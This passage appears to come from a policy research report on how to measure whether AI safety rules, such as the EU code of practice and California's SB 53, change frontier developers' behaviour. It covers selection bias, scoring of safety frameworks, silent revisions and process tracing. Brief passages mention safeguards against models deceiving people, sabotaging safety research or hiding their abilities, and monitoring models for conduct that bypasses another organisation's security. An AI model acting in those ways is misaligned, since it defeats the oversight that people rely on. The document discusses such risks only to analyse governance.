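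gap = effect on signatories + (signatories' testing time without the code − the other company's testing time)

The bracket is the selection bias. Its sign depends on which companies sign:

| Who signs | Signatories without the code | Signatories with the code | Company that refused | Apparent effect (true effect: 2 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies, because signing costs them little | 18 days | 20 days | 10 days | 10 days |
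| Companies no more or less careful than the rest | 10 days | 12 days | 10 days | 2 days |
| Careless companies, because they want a better reputation | 8 days | 10 days | 14 days | −4 days |

Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between the companies but not a difference in how they already planned to change. If the careful companies that accepted the rule went from 12 days to 20 but had already planned to reach 18, while the other company stayed at 10, the method would estimate an effect of eight days instead of two.

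Even an unbiased estimate would apply only to companies that chose to sign. In the first row, a binding 20-day minimum would add ten days at the company that refused, five times what the code added at the signatories.

The bias works differently when companies help write the rule. Suppose four large developers plan to give testers 10, 15, 20 and 25 days. A first draft of the rule requires 20 days, which would add 10 days at one company and 5 at another, or 3.75 on average across the four. The developers then persuade the drafters to require only 10, so all four comply without changing their plans. If smaller companies outside the rule give testers 8 days on average, the four developers still average 9.5 days more, and a careless evaluator would attribute the whole difference to the rule.

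Endogenous adoption can also make a useful law look harmful. Suppose incidents at the large developers are about to rise from 10 to 20 a year, and lawmakers respond with a rule that limits the rise to 15. If incidents at other companies stay at 10, difference-in-differences will attribute five extra incidents a year to the rule, when it prevented five.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations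 of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

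The two groups had made nearly the same promises but still differed by 24 percentage points. A gap of that size between signatories and non-signatories of another code could therefore easily have nothing to do with signing.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also scored higher, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. But these six are the July 2023 group without Inflection, so the data can barely separate early signing from membership. Inflection signed early, never joined the forum and scored 36.7%. This is weak evidence, from only one company, that the type of company mattered more than the date it signed.

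Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had made the commitments, and they had no scores from before then, so their study measures how well companies kept their promises, not what the promises changed. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but the researchers attribute this to market forces. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Companies may have kept mainly the promises that suited them, but they also have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and the study counted only public evidence.

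### Signatories of the EU code

Comparing all signatories of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with all non-signatories would reveal little about frontier safety. In September 2026, the list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many signatories, such as the business-software company ServiceNow, probably have no duties under it.

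The list of signatories has also changed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. Accexible was still on the European Commission list in April 2026 but not in September. A researcher who used only the latest list would miss companies that had signed and then left.

Companies also choose which rules to accept. xAI accepted one chapter of the code and has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta rejected the whole code but agreed in July 2026 to sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026) writes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta had been working on such labels since February 2024. A simple comparison of signatories with other companies would credit the labelling code with work that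 Meta began more than two years before it agreed to sign.

Meta gave legal reasons for rejecting the general-purpose code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Neither reason indicates whether Meta planned to test its models less carefully than its rivals.

Meta is a poor control for several reasons besides selection. One is that the AI Act binds it with or without the code. Suppose a developer would give testers 10 days with no European rules, 16 under the Act alone, and 20 under the Act and the code. Even a perfect comparison with Meta could show only the four days that the code adds, not the ten that the Act and the code add together.

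The Commission also treats signatories differently from other developers. It promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta, which did not sign, might therefore test more than it otherwise would, to satisfy officials who are watching it more closely. Comparing signatories with Meta would then make the code look less effective than it is.

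Meta is only one company, so a permutation test against the other four large American developers can't reach significance at the 5% level. Including the big Chinese developers, which also have not signed, would add observations, but their testing may follow different trends.

### Who wrote the EU code

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code, and about 1,000 participants could comment (Euronews, 2025). The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process and concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The groups said the Commission gave privileged access to companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. In June 2025, shortly before the code appeared, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code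 of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made a similar complaint about a few leading American companies.

These critics are not neutral. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence. The European Writers' Council, a participant that objected in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), represents authors, who have an interest in how AI companies use copyrighted work. But the Commission does not deny that industry had a large part in the code, so the dispute is over how much the companies weakened it. IAPP reported that Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen recommended the code to companies with the words "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs".

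Meta took part too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". If the drafters softened the text in response, then in a comparison Meta would be a control that had helped shape the rule it later refused.

### Who wrote the American laws

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. The first, SB 1047, became the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, a narrower bill.

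In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a requirement to Wiener's AI safety bill for yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, according to the California State Assembly analysis. In late August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry. The legislature then removed the audits, though they would not have started until 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

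Legislators made dozens more changes to the bill by 5 September. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that these came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The Public Press found that the final law cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and required developers to report stolen code only if the theft led to physical harm. Because so many parties were involved, it is hard to tell which changes the companies obtained. Gizmodo, citing Politico, says the technology industry was partly responsible for one change, which spared developers from giving more detailed information.

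SB 53 also lets companies influence their duties after it becomes law. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said of the bill that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). A developer that plans to give testers 12 days can promise 10 in its framework and comply without changing anything.

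Developers influenced New York's RAISE Act at least indirectly. The legislature amended the act to match California's SB 53 more closely, so concessions that companies had won in California could carry over to New York without further lobbying there.

As Brookings puts it, SB 53 turned a patchwork of self-regulation into law. High compliance by the major developers is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything. The conduct of a developer that had no framework, or a weak one, before the law would be more informative.

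### What OpenAI opposed, and when

Press accounts disagree on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says it did, in 2024. Constantin (2026), whose title is *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, does not give that date. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, says OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill. The 2024 date fits a different bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI did oppose, according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

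OpenAI's main public statement on state regulation in 2025 was a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane does not mention SB 53, but he asks California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signs the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, so under this proposal it could have met California's requirements without doing anything more. OpenAI (2025) introduced the letter by warning against a "patchwork of state rules".

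It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI resisted SB 53's approach, but not that it publicly opposed the bill by name. It may have opposed the bill more directly in private. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against it. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the result, though it had not endorsed the bill (Fortune, 2025).

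The letter also affects how to interpret OpenAI's signature on the EU code. A company that hoped its signature would count in California had a reason to sign unrelated to Europe or its own safety practices.

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

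By then OpenAI was already tightening its own security, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, head of the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could protect established companies by raising costs for newer ones, but might also be necessary. Whether OpenAI wants the rules for protection from competitors or because they are necessary, it will probably comply quickly if California adopts them, and much of its improvement will have come before the amendment. A researcher could see the amendment's effect more easily at developers that had not asked for it and had not yet started such monitoring.

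### When developers' influence helps

Involving developers can also improve a rule, because they know which tests are feasible and where their own controls are weak. OpenAI's proposal, for example, addresses a gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

A modest rule that companies can follow may achieve more than a strict one they can't. Suppose four developers each give testers eight days. If a law requires 20 days but only one developer complies, the average increase is three days. If developers persuade lawmakers to require 12 days and all four comply, the average increase is four. To judge whether lobbying improved a rule, researchers would need evidence that the stricter version was unworkable, such as failed trials or engineers' estimates from before the negotiations. A company's claim during the negotiations that a rule is unworkable is weaker evidence, because the company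 benefits if lawmakers believe it.

A law that only writes down existing practice can also stop companies from abandoning it later, because a large developer that does so risks a fine. Transformer adds that published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, which would give companies another reason not to fall below them.

Evidence of this effect would have to come from a time when companies had a reason to cut back. The most direct evidence would be an internal document showing that a developer considered dropping a practice but kept it because of the law. Researchers could also compare practices within the same company. Suppose a law made ten of a developer's safety practices compulsory and left another ten voluntary. If the developer still followed nine of the compulsory practices and five of the voluntary ones after two years of intense competition, the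 law might have preserved four practices. But lawmakers may have chosen the ten practices that companies were least likely to drop, particularly if the companies helped write the list.

Comparing the same practice at different companies can reduce this problem. If developers below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold stopped publishing frameworks while those just above it continued, the law would plausibly explain the difference. But few developers are likely to be close to the threshold, and smaller companies may drop a practice because they have less money.

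A larger study could build on the White House scores by scoring the same companies again on the same 30 indicators, then comparing the indicators that have since become legal duties with those that remain voluntary. If scores fell on the voluntary indicators but held steady on the compulsory ones, that would suggest the law had kept disclosures in place. It would be weaker evidence about the companies' practices, because a company can stop publishing evidence of something it still does.

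## Scoring what developers publish

Researchers systematically score developers' documents, and these scores are the most mature public data on frontier developers. But they measure what companies write, so a score can change because a company behaves differently, because it describes the same behaviour differently, or because the researchers have changed how they score.

### Safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorts them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and up to 100% if it commits to the practice firmly and in detail.

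The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's came first with 34%, OpenAI's second with 33%, and Cohere's last with 8%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most developers could greatly raise their scores by copying commitments that others have published.

It is less clear that they could keep those commitments. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% on governance, while Google DeepMind scored 12%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework.

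Rankings also depend on what the scorers read. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's scored 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A single round of scores cannot show what a rule changed, and it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study and lost points on several criteria. xAI promised in its February 2025 draft that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications.

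### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a longer history. University researchers give AI companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from training data to policies on misuse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the third edition:

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score |
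|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies wrote for the index | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for the other six | 41 |

The scoring method changed in both 2024 and 2025, so the higher scores in 2024 and much lower scores in 2025 are not enough to conclude that transparency improved and then collapsed. In 2024 companies could earn points by publishing new information in their reports, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They made some of the others stricter because companies had been earning points for statements of little use, such as that a language model can generate text.

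Comparing the same companies removes one of these problems. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. But the questions had still changed, so some of each fall may reflect the harder test. Evidence of a decline is clearest when a company stops disclosing a specific fact. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted. It did not publish these figures in 2025, even though its total score that year was far higher than in 2023.

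The 2025 edition also provides rare direct evidence on selection bias. Companies that signed all or part of the EU code scored 11.2 points higher than the others. But most of the information dates from May and June 2025, before the code was published, and Wan and colleagues believe the code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. The signatories were probably already more transparent. Much of the gap is also due to IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the gap would be about 4 points.

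### Changes that developers don't announce

Zhu measures whether a developer tells readers what it has changed in its framework, which neither project measures. The study traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. It counts as a commitment any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, however weakly.

A commitment can be new, unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, or moved to another document. A change is "material" if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force is not a material change.

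Zhu then compares each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two versions of the silent revision rate:

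strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 118/392, or 30%. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account that Zhu could find.

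Microsoft partly announced its move to yearly discussions of its framework. In the changelog, it mentioned "adjusting" the schedule but not that the discussions would become less frequent. OpenAI made a silent change. In an early version of its framework, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. In the next version, it left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and it did not mention this in any of the changelog's twelve items.

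The rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If a company loosens five related promises without announcing any of the changes, the researcher could count five silent changes or one. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The study also finds that 75% of changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that three-quarters of all revisions were weakenings. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%, though that would be too generous to the developers because a new promise can be trivial. The 75% also includes changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed changes, it falls to 70%.

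### Coding by language models

Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked and corrected part of it. Later checks used Claude models too. No human other than Zhu coded any of the changes independently.

The checks were thorough, and they show that the lenient rate depends heavily on how a coder interprets vague changelog entries. Three fresh runs of the model differed from Zhu's codes on 249 of the 710 rows. After re-examining these rows, Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

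Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if coders always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was at least 0.92 on whether and how a commitment had changed, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change counted as announced or partly announced.

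This matters for one of the study's most striking results, that developers are more often silent about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result therefore depends on the distinction that the coders found hardest to agree on.

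Agreement between Claude models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because related models may misread a passage in the same way. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers in the study, which could bias the scores. Zhu has published the coding sheet and the sample, so human coders could check for both problems.

### Revisions before and after SB 53

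SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this duty made developers more open about their changes, silent revision rates should have fallen after the law took effect. The data are small enough to show in full:

| Revision | New version dated | Material changes | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 0.56 |
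| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 0.57 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 0.75 |
| *SB 53 takes effect* | *January 2026* | | |
| Microsoft, first to second version | February 2026 | 21 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 0.67 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 0.67 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 0.48 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 0.71 |

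The pooled rate was 0.60 before the law (92 of 153 changes) and 0.67 after it (160 of 239). Zhu notes that the new duty "coincided with no reduction in silence".

A permutation test provides no evidence that the law reduced silence. The three earlier rates average 0.63 and the five later ones average 0.68, a rise of 0.05. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight revisions to label "before". If the law had reduced silence, the real labelling should give one of the largest falls among the 56. Instead, 41 of the 56 labellings, including the real one, give a result at least as favourable to the law, so the p-value is 41/56, or 0.73. Using the pooled rates gives 46/56, or 0.82. The lowest p-value the test could have produced is 1/56, so that limit does not explain these high values.

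#### Why this doesn't show that the law failed

The data provide no evidence that silence fell. They provide no evidence that it rose either, since a test of whether SB 53 made developers less open gives a p-value of 16/56, or 0.29. The 392 changes are not independent, but even if they were, the pooled data would be compatible with anything from a fall in silence of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

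A developer could also comply fully with SB 53 and still have a high silent revision rate. The law requires a justification for changes to the framework, which a company can write without listing each change. Zhu found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes, and that finding is more relevant to testing compliance than the rate is.

It is also unclear whether the law applies to every company in the later group. METR's list of developers subject to the state laws includes only two of the five, Anthropic and Google. Both also appear in the earlier group. Anthropic's rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while Google DeepMind's fell from 0.75 to 0.48.

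#### Why it doesn't show that the law worked

A defender of SB 53 could get a better result from the same documents by including five revisions that the table leaves out. For each of them, Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked, and Zhu treats their silent rate as zero. One came before 2026 and four came later. Including them would lower the average silent rate from 0.63 to 0.47 before 2026 and from 0.68 to 0.38 afterward, so a small rise would become a fall. But all five redlines are from Anthropic, which published the first in May 2025, before SB 53 was law.

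Moving the dividing line has a similar effect. Microsoft dated its new framework only a month after the law took effect and may have written most of it in 2025. With Microsoft in the earlier group, the average falls from 0.68 to 0.63.

Neither version shows what the rates would have been without SB 53. Many other things influenced developers in those months, including the EU code, which had already begun to require changelogs from its signatories.

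#### Why dates can't be shuffled

More basically, the permutation test wrongly treats all 56 ways of choosing which three revisions came before the law as equally likely, though some are impossible. Anthropic's second version could not have come after its third, and Naver's July 2026 revision could not have come before the law if OpenAI's April 2025 revision came after it.

A law's start date puts all the early revisions in one group and all the late ones in the other, so a trend over time can look like an effect of the law. For example, if frameworks grow longer every year and changelogs don't keep up, later revisions will contain more changes that the changelogs don't mention, whether or not a law is passed. Random assignment would tend to spread early and late revisions across both groups.

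A researcher could allow only labellings in which every "before" revision comes earlier than every "after" revision. With eight revisions there are seven places to put the dividing line, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/7, or about 0.14. Four of the seven give a result at least as favourable to the law as the real date does, so the p-value is 0.57. This test still assumes that the rates would have had no trend without the law.

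### Conduct that doesn't follow the text

A company may not do what its framework says. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company may also take precautions that it never publishes. Readers therefore can't tell from the text alone whether a company that publishes more is more careful.

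A company can also keep its promises and still follow poor practices. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a practice, not how good the practice is. A company can earn points for defining the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, even if it sets that level so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

A law can change a framework's score without changing the developer's conduct, or the reverse. Suppose a developer gives outside testers 20 days with each new model, and its framework promises to do so. Once SB 53 imposes fines for broken promises, the company's lawyers change "will" to "may", but the testers still get 20 days. The framework's score falls because the scorers give less credit for discretionary language. If the company instead keeps the promise but cuts other tests that the framework never mentioned, the score stays the same while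 testing gets worse.

### Writing for the scorer

Companies know about these scores and can try to raise them. The transparency index sends each company its initial score and invites a response. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. These gains are about as large as the score gap between signatories of the EU code and other companies.

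Some of the new disclosures are useful in themselves. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. In the earlier study of the White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say that the index led some companies to disclose more. The two studies did not cover exactly the same companies. Still, the improvement shows how a score can rise without any change in security, because a company can earn the point by describing protections it already had.

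Anyone who used the index to evaluate a law passed in 2025 could easily mistake this response for an effect of the law. A better design would still measure only disclosure, but it would keep the indicators fixed, use only documents that companies had published for other readers, and hide dates and company names from the scorers where possible.

Specific wording can be better evidence of a rule's influence than an average score. Wan and colleagues point out that Google's September 2025 framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code lists as a systemic risk. The match suggests that the code influenced what Google wrote, but only evidence from inside the company could show that it also changed how Google tests its models.

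## Case histories of single developers

In process tracing, a researcher studies a single decision inside one company, lists the explanations that could account for it, and looks for evidence that would be expected under one explanation but not the others. The method needs no control group, but it answers a narrower question than the statistical methods. According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development, it can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. For example, a researcher might establish that a developer extended its testing because of SB 53, but could establish that the law added ten days only if the company had also recorded how long it would otherwise have tested.

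### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out four tests that process tracers still use. They differ in what a researcher learns from finding a clue and from failing to find it. Suppose a developer gave outside testers more time in early 2026, and the hypothesis is that SB 53 was the reason:

| Test | Example of a clue | If the researcher finds it | If it turns out to be false or missing |
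|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Testing time rose in the quarter when SB 53 took effect | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The company made the decision after the bill existed | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A memo from the time tells staff to extend testing because of SB 53 | Strongly supported | Only a little less likely, because the company may have decided in a meeting |
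| Doubly decisive | A complete, honest record of the decision gives SB 53 as the only reason | Confirmed, and the rivals ruled out | Ruled out, if the record gives only other reasons |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker clues.

Early accounts treated the tests as pass or fail. *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) uses probabilities instead, and its supplementary materials restate the old tests in those terms. Let H be the hypothesis and K the clue. In a perfect hoop test, P(K | H) = 1, so a missing clue rules out H. In a perfect smoking-gun test, P(K | not H) = 0, so finding the clue proves H. A doubly decisive test meets both conditions. In a straw-in-the-wind test, the two probabilities differ and both lie between 0 and 1.

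### The weight of one clue

Real clues almost never reach 0 or 1. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, therefore drop the four categories and compare two named explanations directly, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × P(clue | H₁) / P(clue | H₂)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For example, in its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, the same deadline that SB 53 sets for justifying a change. H₁ is the hypothesis that Anthropic wrote this promise because of SB 53, and H₂ is the hypothesis that it was continuing its habit of publishing its changes.

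Suppose a company writing to satisfy SB 53 would use such wording 60% of the time, and a company following its own habits would use it 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.03 = 20. Someone who began with even odds on H₁ should now put them at 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. A sceptic who began at 1 to 9 should move to 20 to 9, or 69%.

Both percentages are guesses. Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are partly arbitrary, and they see locating disagreements as one of the method's main uses. A critic who thinks 30 days is a common corporate deadline might raise the 3% to 15%, which cuts the ratio to four. The two sides then know they disagree about how common 30-day deadlines are, and they can check that.

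Fairfield and Charman also measure the strength of a clue in decibels, as 10 × log₁₀ of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 20 is 13 decibels. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. By that standard, many supposed smoking guns are weak. In an example they take from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, the clue has a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, which they point out is only 6 decibels.

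Researchers can easily count the same evidence twice. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, reported that Anthropic had released a plan for complying with SB 53. The report draws on Anthropic's own blog post, so it adds almost no evidence for a researcher who has already counted the post.

### Traces a rule should leave

If a rule changed what a developer does, a researcher can look for five kinds of trace:

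- Company documents repeat the law's wording. Arbitrary details such as "30 days" are the best evidence, because companies wrote about catastrophic risk long before any law required it.
- The change comes just before a legal deadline. This is weaker when several laws start at about the same time.
- Internal records give the legal duty as the reason for the change.
- The company assigns staff or money to the duty, for example by hiring someone to write the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.
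- The change is missing where the duty doesn't apply, such as at companies or for models below the law's thresholds.

Outsiders can usually see only documents and dates, so the public record is much better evidence of why a company changed its written policies than of why it changed its conduct.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's compliance framework is the clearest of the four cases. The company released it 13 days before SB 53 took effect, with a post that named the law, its start date and its requirement to publish a framework. The framework also repeats the law's wording. Given this evidence, the law almost certainly influenced the framework.

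The main rival explanation is the EU code, which Anthropic had signed. As Zhu explains, the code requires signatories to include a changelog with each framework update, describing how and why the framework changed. SB 53 requires only a justification, so the 30 days in Anthropic's promise match California's law, while the changelog matches the EU code. Other wording also matches the EU code. In March 2026 Anthropic added risk tiers for harmful manipulation to what it calls its "systemic risk categories". "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

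Where two causes may both have contributed, Fairfield and Charman advise treating the combination as a separate hypothesis. The table does this with invented probabilities and equal odds at the start:

| Why Anthropic wrote the promise | P(30 days and a justification) | P(changelog) | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 23% |
| EU code alone | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.054 | 7% |
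| Both | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 68% |
| Anthropic's own habits | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.018 | 2% |

The exact percentages mean little, but "both" remains more probable than "SB 53 alone" as long as a company with the EU code in mind is more likely to promise a changelog than one considering only SB 53.

There is much less evidence about conduct. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. If so, the law changed Anthropic's documents more than its work. Outsiders also can't trace how the compliance framework developed, because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions.

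Wu reports that Anthropic also argued SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their transparency commitments "quietly later". In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic revised its main voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the old version, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place. In the new one, it promises a delay only while it has a significant lead and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a similar model. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights when security required it.

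The hypothesis that SB 53 locks existing safety promises in place fails a hoop test, because Anthropic loosened its pause commitment. But the law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change, so a narrower hypothesis is that SB 53 made Anthropic explain itself. Anthropic did explain the change at length, saying that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". It had also published a long account of its October 2024 revision, before SB 53 existed, so it would probably have explained this change even without the law.

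SB 53 is also unlikely to have caused the loosening, because Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in the 2024 revision, before the law passed. It replaced the commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account.

One group of Anthropic's commitments, those on security audits, probably gained legal force but lost detail. Anthropic removed them from its scaling policy, and the closest match is now in its compliance framework, which it presents as its answer to SB 53. In the old text, Anthropic expected testing by renowned outside experts and an audit of a sample of security controls. The new text describes controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

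None of this shows whether Anthropic became safer or less safe. It loosened its promise to pause, but six months later, in August 2026, it still announced a pause in some of its training.

### OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, but would treat the model as if it did. The company's precautions included automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, according to Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex warns unprecedented cybersecurity risks* (2026).

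Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) covers both sides. The group pointed out that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

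OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a High cyber rating alone does not make the extra safeguards necessary. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

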